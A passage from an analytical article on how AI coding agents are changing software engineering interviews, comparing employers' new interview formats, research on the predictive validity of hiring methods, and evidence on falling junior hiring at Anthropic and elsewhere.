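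Another of Exponent's examples shows that a small coding question can test more than writing code. The interviewer pasted in a single sentence asking how many lines some text would take up at a given width, and then said nothing. The question didn't say whether words could be split across lines. The text "the cat sat" fits on two lines of six characters if they can, but needs three if they can't. The candidate started coding too quickly and needed a hint. He thought afterward that the interviewer cared little about the solution and wanted to see how he would handle a vague problem.

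Rieseberg used to value coding tests for showing how quickly a candidate could define a problem. A deliberately vague question like this one tests that directly, and the candidate does not need Claude for it. So Rieseberg could have kept a short coding interview and changed the questions. He might reply that with such questions the coding part adds nothing, and the interviewer may as well just discuss the problem.

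Google has released no results from the pilot. Exponent says Google plans to expand it if it goes well, but does not say how Google will judge that.

### Elicit

Elicit's interviews come closest to the one Dogan described. In the deeper technical sessions, candidates work on their own computers with any tools they like and direct coding agents through a task too large to finish in the time allowed. Interviewers assess what candidates do first and whether they chose it deliberately, how well they explain their decisions, and whether they notice risky assumptions. They also look at code quality and how candidates keep track of several agents working at once.

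One strong candidate spent the first ten minutes reading the specification and working out a plan with an agent, including which requirements to postpone. Most candidates missed a gap in the specification that would affect the design, but this one noticed it and wrote down an assumption to cover it. Meanwhile, other agents researched software libraries and looked for faults in the plan. The candidate did not finish every requirement but could explain each choice.

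Elicit finds it easy to reject candidates who turn off Claude Code's permission checks and accept every change unread, even when the result more or less works. Fewer candidates than it expected plan before they start, and many skim and approve long lists of changes that they cannot have reviewed. Candidates clearly differ a lot in this interview, which is a minimum requirement for a useful test, but Elicit has not reported whether those who plan well are better engineers on the job.

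Elicit has kept some of its older methods. It bans AI from its interviews on values, product sense and system design, and for some jobs it still sets toy coding problems early on to check that candidates are fluent in a programming language. It uses these problems as a low bar and ranks candidates on the later sessions. This makes sense if coding skill matters up to a threshold and not much beyond it.

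The company does not expect the arrangement to last. It suggests that models may one day write code so reliably that checking their Python will be as pointless as checking a compiler's assembly. Rieseberg makes almost the same comparison but applies it to the present.

### Employers that keep AI out

On 2 November, six days after Rieseberg's essay, the trading firm Jane Street published *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, about how AI had affected its interviews. Most of its engineers use language models every day to write, read, debug and review code, but the firm says most rounds will remain traditional coding interviews without AI. In these, the candidate works on a programming problem with one or two interviewers and talks while coding.

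Jane Street agrees with Rieseberg that the job has changed. It writes that generating code has become easy and that taste, lasting abstractions and checking that software is correct matter more. In summer 2026 it began trying interview rounds on these subjects with candidates recruited from universities. These interviews involve less coding, more design and verification, and some use of language models. But the company does not think it needs a language model to recognise people with "great instincts for building software".

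Jane Street also differs from Canva in how it treats candidates who are new to AI. They can do well without a worked-out method for using agents, and the firm does not expect everyone to use the same tools. This makes sense if engineers can learn the tools quickly after joining, but if directing agents well takes years to learn, the firm will miss some people who are very good at it.

Other employers use AI-assisted interviews only for certain jobs. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, does this and tells candidates beforehand. At Microsoft, only groups that focus on AI, such as CoreAI and Copilot, hold these interviews, according to the coaching firm IGotAnOffer.

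The best-known evidence that large companies have kept algorithm questions is an Interviewing.io survey in which none of 52 interviewers at the largest technology companies had seen their employer move away from those questions. LeadDev called the survey "recent" in May 2026, but it is almost certainly the one that Orosz published in September 2025, which had 45 respondents at Big Tech companies and seven at newer giants such as Uber and Stripe. Meta started its AI-assisted round in October 2025, and Google's pilot came later. The survey therefore cannot show how large companies interviewed in 2026, although Meta did keep an algorithm round.

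In the survey, however, 58% of the interviewers at Big Tech companies had changed their questions to make hidden AI use harder. Some at Amazon disguised familiar problems with new wording, and some at Microsoft worded questions to mislead ChatGPT. Interviewers also asked candidates what removing a particular line of code would do, or repeated a question later to see whether the answer changed. At Meta, candidates had to share their whole screen and turn off any background blur.

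Tricks that exploit the weaknesses of 2025 models have probably stopped working. Follow-up questions should stay useful for longer, because a candidate who understands the code can answer them quickly, but an AI assistant that listens to the call can answer them too. Asking the same question twice is also unreliable, because an honest but nervous candidate may give two different answers.

Meeting in person deals with most of this, but companies have to pay for flights and hotels, find rooms and persuade engineers to give up their time. Sarah Doughty of Talentlab told LeadDev that after several years of layoffs, engineers may not be very willing to do so. Orosz expects even companies that bring back in-person interviews to keep early screening remote, which leaves the stage with the most candidates open to hidden AI use.

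That stage already seems to be working poorly. Khimani (2026), in *LeetCode Is Dying, But What Will Come Next?*, reports that managers were seeing 40% to 50% of candidates get perfect scores on existing technical screens. An employer that wants to interview only one candidate in ten would then have four or five times as many perfect scorers as interview places. Fardeen Khimani sells a replacement, a simulated work task in which candidates may use AI, so he has an interest in making the old tests look bad. Still, one would expect a lot of perfect scores if many candidates secretly used AI.

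Ilya Tillis of the testing company Codility told LeadDev that some startups were turning off the features that detect pasted text or a switch to another window, and were telling candidates to use any tool they wanted.

### Which weakness each change addresses

The table compares how far each employer's approach deals with hidden AI use and with a tested skill that has lost its value.

| Employer | Approach | Hidden AI use | Skill that has lost its value |
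|---|---|---|---|
| Canva | Requires AI on a large, vague task | Little left to hide | Tests decisions and review of AI-written code |
| Meta | Allows AI in one of two coding rounds | Solved in one round; screen sharing helps in the other | Partly; both rounds still reward knowledge of algorithms |
| Google | Is piloting AI in code comprehension and interviews more people in person | Uses both permission and supervision | Tests reading and repairing code in the pilot |
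| Elicit | Has candidates direct agents, after a basic coding check for some jobs | Little left to hide in the main sessions | Tests planning, priorities and review |
| Jane Street | Keeps most rounds free of AI and is trying out others | Interviewers work through problems with candidates | Addressed only in the trial rounds |
| Employers that only supervise an old test | Keep the questions and watch the candidate | Largely solved | Not addressed |
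| Rieseberg's team | Has dropped the coding interview | No test left to cheat on | Drops the skill without yet testing another |

Allowing AI removes the unfair advantage of using it secretly, but does not by itself make a test relevant. If an employer let candidates use Claude on a standard LeetCode puzzle, nearly everyone would solve it and the scores would not be useful. When Canva and Elicit allowed AI, they also had to write new tasks.

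New tasks can also become too easy for AI. Google, Elicit and Lesse's team at Anthropic are interested in having candidates review code, but GitLab, which makes a software development platform, has run into problems with this approach. GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group* reports that AI assistants now find 90% to 99% of common problems in code and suggest fixes. The company fears that its existing interview can no longer distinguish an engineer with good judgement from someone who can get "a passable review" out of an AI tool, and it has set up a group to redesign the process. Reviewing code is closer to what engineers now do than writing it by hand, but a review question with a list of standard faults may be just as easy for Claude as a React challenge.

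Larger employers tend to add a new interview round and keep an old one. According to LeadDev, they do this because they have many interviewers to retrain, want a process they can defend and repeat, and find candidates harder to rank on open-ended tasks. Keeping both rounds is also a reasonable hedge when nobody knows how well an old test still predicts job performance.

Suppose an employer gives equal weight to an AI-assisted round with a validity of 0.3 and a traditional round whose scores are unrelated to it. If the traditional round also has a validity of 0.3, the combined score reaches 0.42. If the traditional round has fallen to 0.1, the combined score is 0.28, hardly worse than the AI-assisted round alone. Keeping the traditional round does much harm only if it has become worthless, which reduces the combined validity to 0.21. So an employer needs to be fairly sure that a test is useless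 before expecting to gain much from dropping it, apart from the hour saved. Rieseberg is that sure, unlike Meta and Jane Street.

As of early December 2026, no large employer appears to have dropped coding tests altogether. Rieseberg's change at Anthropic covers only his own team, and Canva replaced its traditional round with another coding round. According to Orosz, many startups have dropped algorithm questions and take-home tests, usually in favour of AI-assisted interviews. Even the startups with the least conventional methods look at how people build software. Linear, which makes project-tracking software, pays candidates to work with a team for several days. In the final stage at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, candidates spend a day or two in the company's own code base finding something useful to fix, then present what they did.

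## How well the proposed replacements predict job performance

None of these employers appears to have published figures on how people hired through its new interviews later performed. But psychologists have measured how well older hiring methods predict performance in many kinds of job, and most proposed replacements for the coding interview resemble one of those methods.

### What the older research found

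For more than two decades, the standard source on how well hiring methods predict job performance was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues re-examined the meta-analyses (averages of many studies of one hiring method) behind such summaries and added newer research. They concluded that most methods predict performance less well than Schmidt and Hunter had thought. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side.

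| Hiring method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | One setting in ten falls below | Chance that the higher scorer of two candidates is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample (a piece of the job itself) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
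| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

The last column applies the arcsine formula from earlier to the 2022 estimates.

Many of the older figures were too high because researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. Some studies test applicants and later compare the scores of those hired with their performance. These studies leave out the low scorers, so they may need a large correction. Other studies test current employees who were hired by other means, so their scores usually vary nearly as much as applicants' would. About 80% of the studies are the second kind, but researchers had routinely applied the large correction to every study.

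Suppose ten studies each find a correlation of 0.25, but only two of them tested applicants. If the hires' scores in those two vary 60% as much as all the applicants' scores, the proper correction raises the correlation in each to 0.40. The average across the ten studies is then 0.28, but correcting all ten would raise it to 0.40.

Three other researchers, Oh, Le and Roth, objected that range restriction can also matter in studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, if the employer hired no more than a tenth of applicants using something that correlates above 0.70 with the new test, but they think few studies meet those conditions. In their reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), they add that omitting a small correction makes validity look only modestly lower than it is. If the critics are right about more of the studies, the true values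 may lie between the two columns. Structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones in both columns, but work samples predict it better than structured interviews only in the older one.

Later research using 113 studies from this century lowered the estimate for general cognitive ability tests from 0.31 to 0.23. It did not change the five estimates in the table.

All these studies predate coding agents and cover many kinds of jobs, not software engineering in particular. The figure for work samples needs the most caution, because a work sample is supposed to consist of tasks people do in the job. A React challenge is no longer much of a work sample if Claude writes the React code on the job. The advantage of asking every candidate the same questions depends less on technology, so it is more likely to still hold.

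### Portfolios and taste

Sackett and colleagues' comparison has no entry for portfolios, which Rieseberg is relying on for now. The nearest entries are years of experience and biodata (questionnaires about a person's past). Years of experience barely predict job performance, which supports Rieseberg's low opinion of tenure. Biodata has a validity of 0.38 if the employer scores each answer by how well earlier employees who gave it performed, and 0.22 if experts decide which answers should count. A manager who looks through portfolios for promising signs is doing something like the expert scoring, but without fixed questions. Scoring based on earlier employees' performance requires far more past hires than one team has.

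An employer can read a portfolio in a few minutes. Candidates who already have one don't need to do any extra work, but building one takes evenings and weekends, and people with children or a second job have less free time. Some experienced engineers also have little to show because their best work belongs to their employers.

A good prototype used to be hard to fake because it took weeks to build. TechSpot mentions two fairly new Anthropic engineers who built a working graphical interface for Claude Code in a weekend. Rieseberg takes this as evidence of what newcomers can now do, but it also means that a weak applicant with a coding agent can produce a working prototype.

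Something similar has already happened to cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that AI writing help on Freelancer, an online marketplace for contract work, made letters more polished but less informative. Employers began giving them less weight within six months. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) used data from the same site to model a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. Employers in the model hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

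An employer can probably still learn more from a prototype than from a letter, because someone had to choose what to build. But a candidate with time to spare can have an agent build ten prototypes and show only the best, though picking it takes some taste. The employer can check by asking what the candidate left out and why, or by asking for a change on the spot. That amounts to an interview, so the employer may as well ask every candidate the same questions.

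If interviewers cannot define taste, as Voss complains on Seldo, their ratings of it are likely to be about as useful as those from an unstructured interview. Highhouse and Brooks, whom Romaniuk cites, recommend making such judgements less noisy by splitting them into parts, agreeing on standards beforehand and combining independent ratings. For a prototype, the parts might be whether a first-time user can tell what to do, whether the prototype leaves out features nobody needs, and whether the candidate can name a good idea they dropped.

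Averaging several interviewers' ratings improves prediction even without a better definition. If one interviewer's rating has a validity of 0.19 and any two interviewers' ratings correlate at 0.4, the average of four has a validity of about 0.26. But this takes four people's time and doesn't correct for a preference they all share, such as liking apps that look like their own.

### Whether "hunger" means youth

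Voss suspects that "hunger" is code for youth, and argues that it would be useless for choosing between junior candidates, since most of them are about the same age.

The best reply in Rieseberg's essay is his contrast between hunger and tenure. His main example of a useful newcomer is himself at Notion, when he was already an experienced engineer. People there thought the chief executive would never accept an offline mode that downloaded individual pages. Rieseberg did not know this, so he asked, and found that nobody had checked. Later he tried to get large screens for the company's dashboards and gave up. When a new hire had the same idea a year afterwards, Rieseberg told him not to bother, but the new hire had already asked, and the screens arrived the next day. Rieseberg was only a year older, so his time at the company, rather than his age, had evidently changed his attitude.

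His advice to engineers also describes behavior, such as building a working prototype before anyone has approved it. An interviewer could ask every candidate about something they built without being told to, what problem it solved and who used it. Two 22-year-olds would give different answers, and a 55-year-old newcomer could do well.

This reply is better than anything Rieseberg says about hiring, because he never sets out hunger as a criterion for applicants. But it doesn't remove the whole risk. An interviewer who gives credit for prototypes built over a weekend favours people with free weekends, who are probably younger on average. A manager who only writes "hungry" on a scorecard has no defence against Voss's objection.

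### Open conversation

According to Voss, many employers now fall back on unstructured interviews, free-flowing conversations in which they trust themselves to recognize a good engineer. Voss gives validities of 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.42 for structured ones, which match Sackett and colleagues' figures.

If an employer hires the top tenth of candidates by interview score, the average engineer hired would outperform about 77% of applicants with a validity of 0.42, and about 63% with a validity of 0.19.

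Both kinds of interview take an hour of the candidate's time. For the structured one, someone also has to write the questions and decide what a good answer contains, which takes perhaps a day or two but can be used for every candidate. Structure may not explain the whole gap, since employers who prepare this way may be more careful in other ways too. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from the professional society for workplace psychologists, recommends trained interviewers and questions based on a detailed analysis of the job. A team whose work has changed completely within a year would have to redo that analysis.

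Candidates can still use AI when the interview is a conversation. Elicit has met candidates who used AI live to answer screening questions and others who seemed to be reciting questions that a language model had written beforehand. Some used AI filters to change how they looked on video. Structured interviews are more vulnerable in one respect, because their questions leak and candidates can prepare answers with Claude. Employers can reduce this risk by keeping the topics and scoring fixed while asking follow-up questions about the details of each answer.

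### Watching a candidate direct an agent

Dogan and Elicit both favour what amounts to a work sample of an engineer's current job. The average of 0.33 for older work samples is encouraging, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether AI-assisted interviews predict how engineers perform on the job.

*Better Together* (2025) is fairly relevant, but it studies AI systems that conduct interviews for junior technical jobs. An independent expert scored 60 recorded interviews and agreed with the AI on 96.1% of skill classifications. This agreement does not show that the skills matter at work, and the researchers did not observe long-run job performance.

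In the most relevant experiment, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, 2025) had people lead small teams through puzzles such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Each of the three followers had clues that the others lacked, so the leader had to question them, combine the clues and estimate how likely each explanation was. Each leader did six puzzles with human followers and six with AI followers.

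The 249 leaders' scores with the two kinds of team correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after a correction for random error in both tests. Part of the correlation arises because people who are good at such puzzles do well on both tests. But when the researchers adjusted for puzzle skill, reasoning ability and typing speed, the correlation was still 0.52 without the correction for error. The better leaders asked more questions than the others but didn't write more overall.

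Directing agents therefore seems to draw on a fairly stable skill that an interviewer could observe. However, coding agents don't withhold clues until asked, and the researchers compared one laboratory test with another. They describe a comparison with leadership in real workplaces as the crucial next step.

An employer also has to decide what to score and which task to use. *Four Years of GenAI* (Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 people who hire or assess software engineers. Respondents rated critical evaluation of AI output among the most important skills, but were split on whether they preferred candidates who showed skill with AI tools. Romaniuk proposes testing candidates on tickets (items on a team's list of work) that the new hire would soon face. Candidates would use their normal tools, and the employer would stop testing once it had enough evidence to decide. This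 keeps the test close to the job, but Romaniuk's design is a proposal for others to evaluate and has no record of results yet.

Candidates spend an hour or two on such a session and may have to pay for the AI they use. Elicit says its tasks don't require much AI use and that it would reimburse candidates in future. The employer needs an engineer to watch each session and has to keep replacing tasks, because coding tools can now solve most of the tasks in Elicit's interview from two years ago within a couple of minutes. Applicants tend to like this sort of test, though. Romaniuk cites a meta-analysis of 48,750 people, who generally viewed interviews and work samples more favourably than methods less related to the job.

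AI can distort the result if one candidate has a better model than another or gets luckier output. The employer can fix the first problem by giving everyone the same tools.

As agents improve, it also becomes harder to tell which candidates review carefully. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 200 changes and each candidate gets through ten changes in the interview, only about 5% of candidates will see such a mistake. The rest may all look equally competent, including those who approve everything without reading it. Interviewers have to insert mistakes deliberately to test whether candidates would catch rare ones.

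### Trial work

A paid trial is a longer work sample, but Sackett and colleagues give no separate figure for it. Langfuse, which makes developer tools for AI applications, runs a one-day trial at its office from 10:30 to about 17:30. Candidates read the company's handbook and product documentation beforehand, so the trial and preparation together take well over a day. Someone with a job may have to use a day of holiday for each trial.

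Chance has less influence on a longer assessment. A planning mistake that ruins a one-hour interview may set a candidate back only twenty minutes in a trial day. But a company can still waste much of what a trial reveals. Langfuse wants both sides to find out whether they enjoy working together. If colleagues mainly report on that afterwards, the company will have judged a day of realistic work much as it would judge an open conversation. Colleagues could instead score every candidate on the same few things before they compare notes.

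Even a carefully scored day of observed work may not show how someone usually performs, a limit that Sackett and colleagues describe as the difference between maximum and typical performance. Their example is US Army research in which an observer with a checklist watched soldiers do tasks such as repairing a radio. Most people try hard for a short time when they are watched, but their everyday job performance also depends on how much effort they keep up.

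An internship comes closer to measuring that. Voss reports that Shopify has expanded its programme from about 100 interns a year to over 1,000, and that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, set a goal of 1,111 interns for 2026. Voss considers internships slow, expensive and impractical for startups, and points out that a company still needs some way of choosing the interns.

AI distorts trial work less than it distorts the other methods. The candidate uses the team's tools on the team's code, so relying on Claude is part of what the employer wants to see. A trial done at home is less secure, because a friend could help.

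### Voss's AI customer

Voss's own proposal, for junior engineers, tries to fit the most important parts of the job into a couple of hours. One language model plays a customer who wants software. The candidate questions this customer and uses a second model to build something. The employer sees who worked out what the customer really needed. Everyone gets the same interview, which is meant to reveal particular abilities.

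Voss calls one of these product sense, which includes finding the real problem in loose information, questioning what the customer asks for and discovering constraints the customer never mentions. Another is the intelligence to hold a whole system in one's head and spot problems in it. Voss wants to look for this directly rather than with an IQ test. Recent studies give some support to that choice, since they found a validity of 0.23 for general cognitive ability tests.

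For example, a customer who runs a bakery might ask for order sheets in larger print. One candidate has the second model produce a new sheet within minutes. Another asks when the bakery last got an order wrong, and learns that customers phone in changes after the staff have printed the sheets. That candidate solves the problem by building a screen that shows changes as they arrive. The first candidate's program also works, but larger print doesn't help the staff see late changes.

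In theory, this combines the two features best supported by the older research, a common structure and a sample of the work. It would also test how well candidates define problems, which Rieseberg used to value in coding interviews. Voss has not reported any trial of it.

Some evidence suggests that an AI system can play the other people in a test like this. In Weidmann and colleagues' experiment, AI followers ranked leaders much as human followers did. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) describes a test in which a person works with three AI team members while another AI system scores skills such as conflict resolution. The paper compares those scores with expert raters' scores. As with the AI interviewer, agreement with experts does not show that the scores predict job performance.

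Weidmann and colleagues found that leaders who expressed more positive emotion got better results from human teams, but they found no such link for AI teams. Role-play with a simulated baker may therefore be a poor test of how well a candidate would calm a real one whose cake was delivered to the wrong address.

A model may also treat candidates unequally. For example, the baker might mention the phone calls to one person without being asked, but to the next only after repeated questions. The employer would need to set in advance what the customer knows and when it may reveal it, then read some of the transcripts to check that the model followed those rules.

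A bigger threat is that a candidate could paste everything the baker writes into their own model and ask what to say next. The models of December 2026 would probably suggest some very good questions. Before using the interview, an employer should have a model take it alone. If the model passes, the interview has the same weakness as Anthropic's take-home test, where any candidate could at least match Claude's score.

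An employer could find out fairly quickly whether an interview like this predicts job performance by giving it to its current engineers and comparing their scores with their performance ratings. Because the employer did not hire them with this test, range restriction should be much less of a problem than for Rieseberg's old coding interviews. Employees may not try as hard as applicants, and the result would be only as reliable as the ratings. If the true correlation is 0.33, a company would need about 70 engineers for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Anthropic could do that within a month, while a startup with 12 engineers would have to pool its results with other companies.

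## Whether the change helps junior engineers

Most of Rieseberg's essay is advice for junior engineers, and he is more hopeful about them than most people who write about AI and jobs. His evidence is mainly about how they can do well once hired, rather than whether companies will hire them. His own employer had published discouraging figures on hiring eleven days before the essay.

### Cheap prototypes

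Rieseberg argues that when building is expensive, managers approve a few ideas and block the rest, so engineers need status to get their ideas approved. Newcomers have the least status, though they often see problems that their colleagues no longer notice. Rieseberg recalls that Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, asked new staff to pay close attention to anything that seemed odd to them. Now that coding agents have made building cheap, Rieseberg argues, a newcomer can show people a working version of an idea instead of asking for permission to try it.

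The work needed to try an idea affects how much the proposer's record matters. Suppose an idea has a one in twenty chance of saving a company 1,000 days of work, so it is worth 50 days on average. If three engineers would need 60 days each to try it, the trial would take 180 days of work. A sensible manager would refuse unless the proposer's record suggested that the odds were really 18% or better. If two engineers could try it in a weekend, the trial would take four days of work and be worthwhile even at odds of one in 250, so the manager would hardly need to consider who proposed it.

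Rieseberg gives five pieces of advice:

1. Work on what the business needs, not the next task in the backlog. The goals of your manager's manager are often a good guide.
2. Choose a radical idea that would greatly improve the company's chances of reaching those goals.
3. Build a working prototype over a weekend instead of writing requirements documents and lobbying for designers' time.
4. Put one good idea in it. Junior people often hide three excellent ideas among 20 bad ones, and leaders need to grasp the opportunity quickly.
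5. Use your fresh perspective, which helps you understand users and question what colleagues think is impossible.

His main example is the graphical version of Claude Code, whose engineering he now leads. He says people at Anthropic were so used to running Claude Code by typing commands that it took two relatively new engineers, Anthony Morris and Alice Zhao, to try something else. They had a working graphical interface after one weekend, and the first public version came out about eight days later, according to TechSpot.

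This shows that the approach can work, but not how often it does. Rieseberg could tell the same story if 50 newcomers had built prototypes and 48 of those had failed. In addition, Morris and Zhao already worked at Anthropic, where colleagues could turn their prototype into a product.

"Relatively new" also doesn't have to mean early in a career. Rieseberg was already experienced when he joined Notion. Someone who joined last week after 15 years elsewhere brings an outside perspective and a lot of practice in judging code. A company can therefore get much of what Rieseberg values in newcomers without hiring any juniors.

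When building is easy, work can also pile up waiting for people's attention, which Wilmers and colleagues found was now the limit on what Anthropic's agents can achieve. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights their estimate that engineers and researchers would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a week, about two and a half times as many hours as a week has. If a hundred engineers each build a prototype over the weekend, somebody has to decide which ones to look at, and may well start with those from people they already trust, so status would matter again. Rieseberg's advice to show only one idea in a prototype helps, because leaders can judge such a prototype quickly.

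Juniors who have a job also need to learn from it. Some engineers told Anthropic that they had fewer chances to mentor others because people now take their questions to Claude first. One said that junior colleagues "don't come to me with questions as often". Claude may answer faster, but an experienced colleague might notice that the junior is working on the wrong problem. Rieseberg's advice is mostly about getting noticed, and it is less clear how following it would build the judgement that Anthropic's hiring managers now want.

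### Fewer juniors among Anthropic's hires

Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. The company defines juniors by job level, not age. According to Token Runner, which quotes the report at length, job adverts for juniors have fallen particularly sharply since December 2025.

These figures are shares, and a share can fall while the number of people stays the same. Suppose a company hires 100 engineers one year and 300 the next, with 27 juniors each year. The junior share drops from 27% to 9%, but just as many juniors get jobs. The table uses hypothetical numbers to show how the result depends on total hiring.

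| Technical hires in the second year, after 100 in the first | Junior hires in the first year (27%) | Junior hires in the second year (9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 9 |
| 200 | 27 | 18 |
| 300 | 27 | 27 |
| 400 | 27 | 36 |

Anthropic says technical hiring kept growing, but the passages Token Runner quotes don't include a figure, so it is unclear which row is closest.

By a rough estimate, the number of junior technical staff probably rose by around 80%, even as their share fell by a third. The company tripled in size in a year, while technical employees went from 61% to 56% of its staff. If it had started with 1,000 people, 610 would have been technical, about 128 of them junior. After tripling, it would have 1,680 technical employees, about 235 of them junior. The periods don't match exactly, because the junior shares go back to early 2025, but a longer period of growth would make the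 increase larger.

The increase is little comfort to someone applying now, because much of it may date from 2025, before managers changed their priorities. In January 2026, core technical teams began to talk about needing fewer juniors, and by April engineering and research teams were putting less emphasis on hiring at lower levels.

Wilmers and colleagues mainly blame AI for the falling share. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of their reasoning, entry-level work tends to consist of clearly specified tasks, such as writing basic code and finding bugs, and teams that used Claude heavily found that Claude could do more and more of this work. In the April survey, roughly one in three managers of machine learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had led them to cut back on hiring.

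The researchers also found that the number of juniors grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. This is better evidence than the managers' explanations, because a cause that affected the whole company equally, such as an increase in experienced applicants, would not produce that difference. But the jobs where people give Claude complex work may have needed experienced people anyway.

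Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar reason in an interview with the magazine Reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes him as saying that the company hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Senior researchers used to need a large team to run experiments, but Claude can now do much of that team's work. For example, a researcher with a hunch about which of five training methods will work might once have asked five juniors to code the tests. If agents can write all five tests, the hunch is still valuable but the juniors have less to do. The headline overstates Clark's point, since Anthropic still hires some juniors.

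Clark and Rieseberg can both be right, because they mean different kinds of knowledge. Rieseberg thinks an engineer's impact depends less than it did on years of accumulated knowledge of frameworks and libraries, which Claude can supply. Clark means a sense of which experiments are worth running, which people get partly by seeing many experiments fail. Rieseberg also leads product engineering, where a newcomer's view of what confuses users may be more useful than it would be in research. If both are right, juniors should have a better chance on product teams than in research, but the 9% figure covers all of Anthropic's technical hires, so it doesn't show whether they do.

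### Doubts about the report

Bot Mutiny summarises criticism of the report that the Guardian published on 23 October. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the report was written "from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares" and lacked an assessment by independent auditors. Anthropic was then preparing to list on the stock market. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to hand software development to AI while hiring fewer entry-level workers. Anthropic did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

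Anthropic concedes part of Baker's point in the report. It lists steps it has taken to protect its staff, including shares in the company, an early warning system for jobs at risk and moves into new roles. But it says none of these steps directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, and that protecting current employees "will not benefit those not hired to begin with".

Posada's objection is a good reason to be careful with the explanation. A falling junior share helps to sell Claude, because customers may conclude that they could save on junior salaries too. Still, the fall itself is probably real. Outsiders could check it roughly by comparing graduation dates on new employees' LinkedIn profiles over time, so inventing it would be risky for a company about to sell shares.

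It is much harder to check how much of the fall AI caused. Anthropic became far richer and better known during this period, and could presumably attract experienced engineers who would not have applied in early 2025. On 7 July Fortune (2026) reported a study in which start-ups built around AI had about a 20% higher share of senior employees than comparable companies, and had raised roughly 20% more capital per employee. A company with more money per employee can afford more senior people, whether or not agents do the work of juniors.

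### Young developers at other companies

Junior engineers are having trouble well beyond Anthropic. On Seldo, Voss cites Stanford research showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 is nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak, while hiring of senior engineers has continued to grow. The research uses records from the payroll company ADP.

The November 2025 version of the Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine* tests whether troubled companies explain the decline. It covers all occupations, not just software, and compares young people in the jobs most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed jobs, while allowing for changes that affect a whole company. Suppose a retailer starts with 200 young warehouse workers and 200 young developers, and later has 180 warehouse workers and 155 developers. The 10% fall in warehouse workers may reflect a bad year for the company, but a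 bad year that hit everyone equally cannot explain why there are now 14% fewer young developers than young warehouse workers.

Across the companies in the data, the study found a gap of 15 log points, or about 14%, for workers aged 22 to 25. The estimates for other age groups were much smaller and not statistically significant.

The comparison cannot rule out causes that affect jobs exposed to AI at every company. If employers hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then stopped, employment of young developers would fall relative to that of young warehouse workers at the same retailer, even if AI had no effect. Higher interest rates could have a similar effect if companies responded mainly by postponing software projects.

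The timing gives these explanations some support. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University told the Guardian that job markets exposed to AI had begun to worsen before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He also mentioned "AI-washing", in which bosses blame AI for cuts they might have made anyway. Gülen (2025), reporting data from the investment firm SignalFire, described a dramatic downturn in the hiring of new graduates in May 2025, three months after Claude Code launched. Coding agents are very unlikely to have started that downturn, though they may well have made it worse since.

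Employers may also stop hiring juniors because of what they expect AI to do. The newsletter *The Entry Point Is Closing* suggests this could explain a 14% hiring slowdown among 22- to 25-year-olds that Anthropic's researchers found. If so, AI would be causing the slowdown even at companies where it does little of the work so far. The match with the Stanford study's 14% is a coincidence, since that figure measures employment rather than hiring.

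Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic and one of Wilmers's co-authors, wrote in July that AI had not yet had a significant impact on the US labour market. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that he had found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate.

McCrory's finding is compatible with Stanford's. Official US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a computer science graduate who has never worked doesn't count as an unemployed developer. A graduate who works in a café while applying for programming jobs doesn't either, because they count as an employed café worker.

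In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and also found no detectable effect on employment. Real wage growth after 2023 was weaker in the occupations where people used Claude most. The Stanford study, by contrast, found changes more in employment than in pay. Part of the difference may be that totals for an occupation hide changes in age, since an occupation that loses ten juniors and gains ten seniors stays the same size. Edlich and Slok's data also end before the best coding agents were released.

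Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, is a more recent interview study of 58 companies that use Claude. People there described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which suggests why people who already have jobs may notice little. This pattern would mostly hurt people looking for a first job, although companies that pay for Claude are not typical of the whole economy.

### Choosing juniors without a coding interview

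Voss thinks junior hiring has collapsed largely because employers cannot tell which juniors will be good at the new kind of job. Experienced applicants have a track record, but juniors often depend on a test to show what they can do, as some of the graduates on Hume's team did.

Losing a useful test does the most harm to outstanding juniors. In another invented example, an employer expects juniors to perform half a standard deviation worse than experienced applicants on average, and one junior scores two standard deviations above the junior average on a test. If the test's validity among juniors is 0.4, the employer should expect that junior to perform 0.8 standard deviations better than the average junior, and so 0.3 better than the average experienced applicant. If the validity is only 0.1, the expected advantage over the average junior shrinks to 0.2, and the average experienced applicant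 looks like the better choice.

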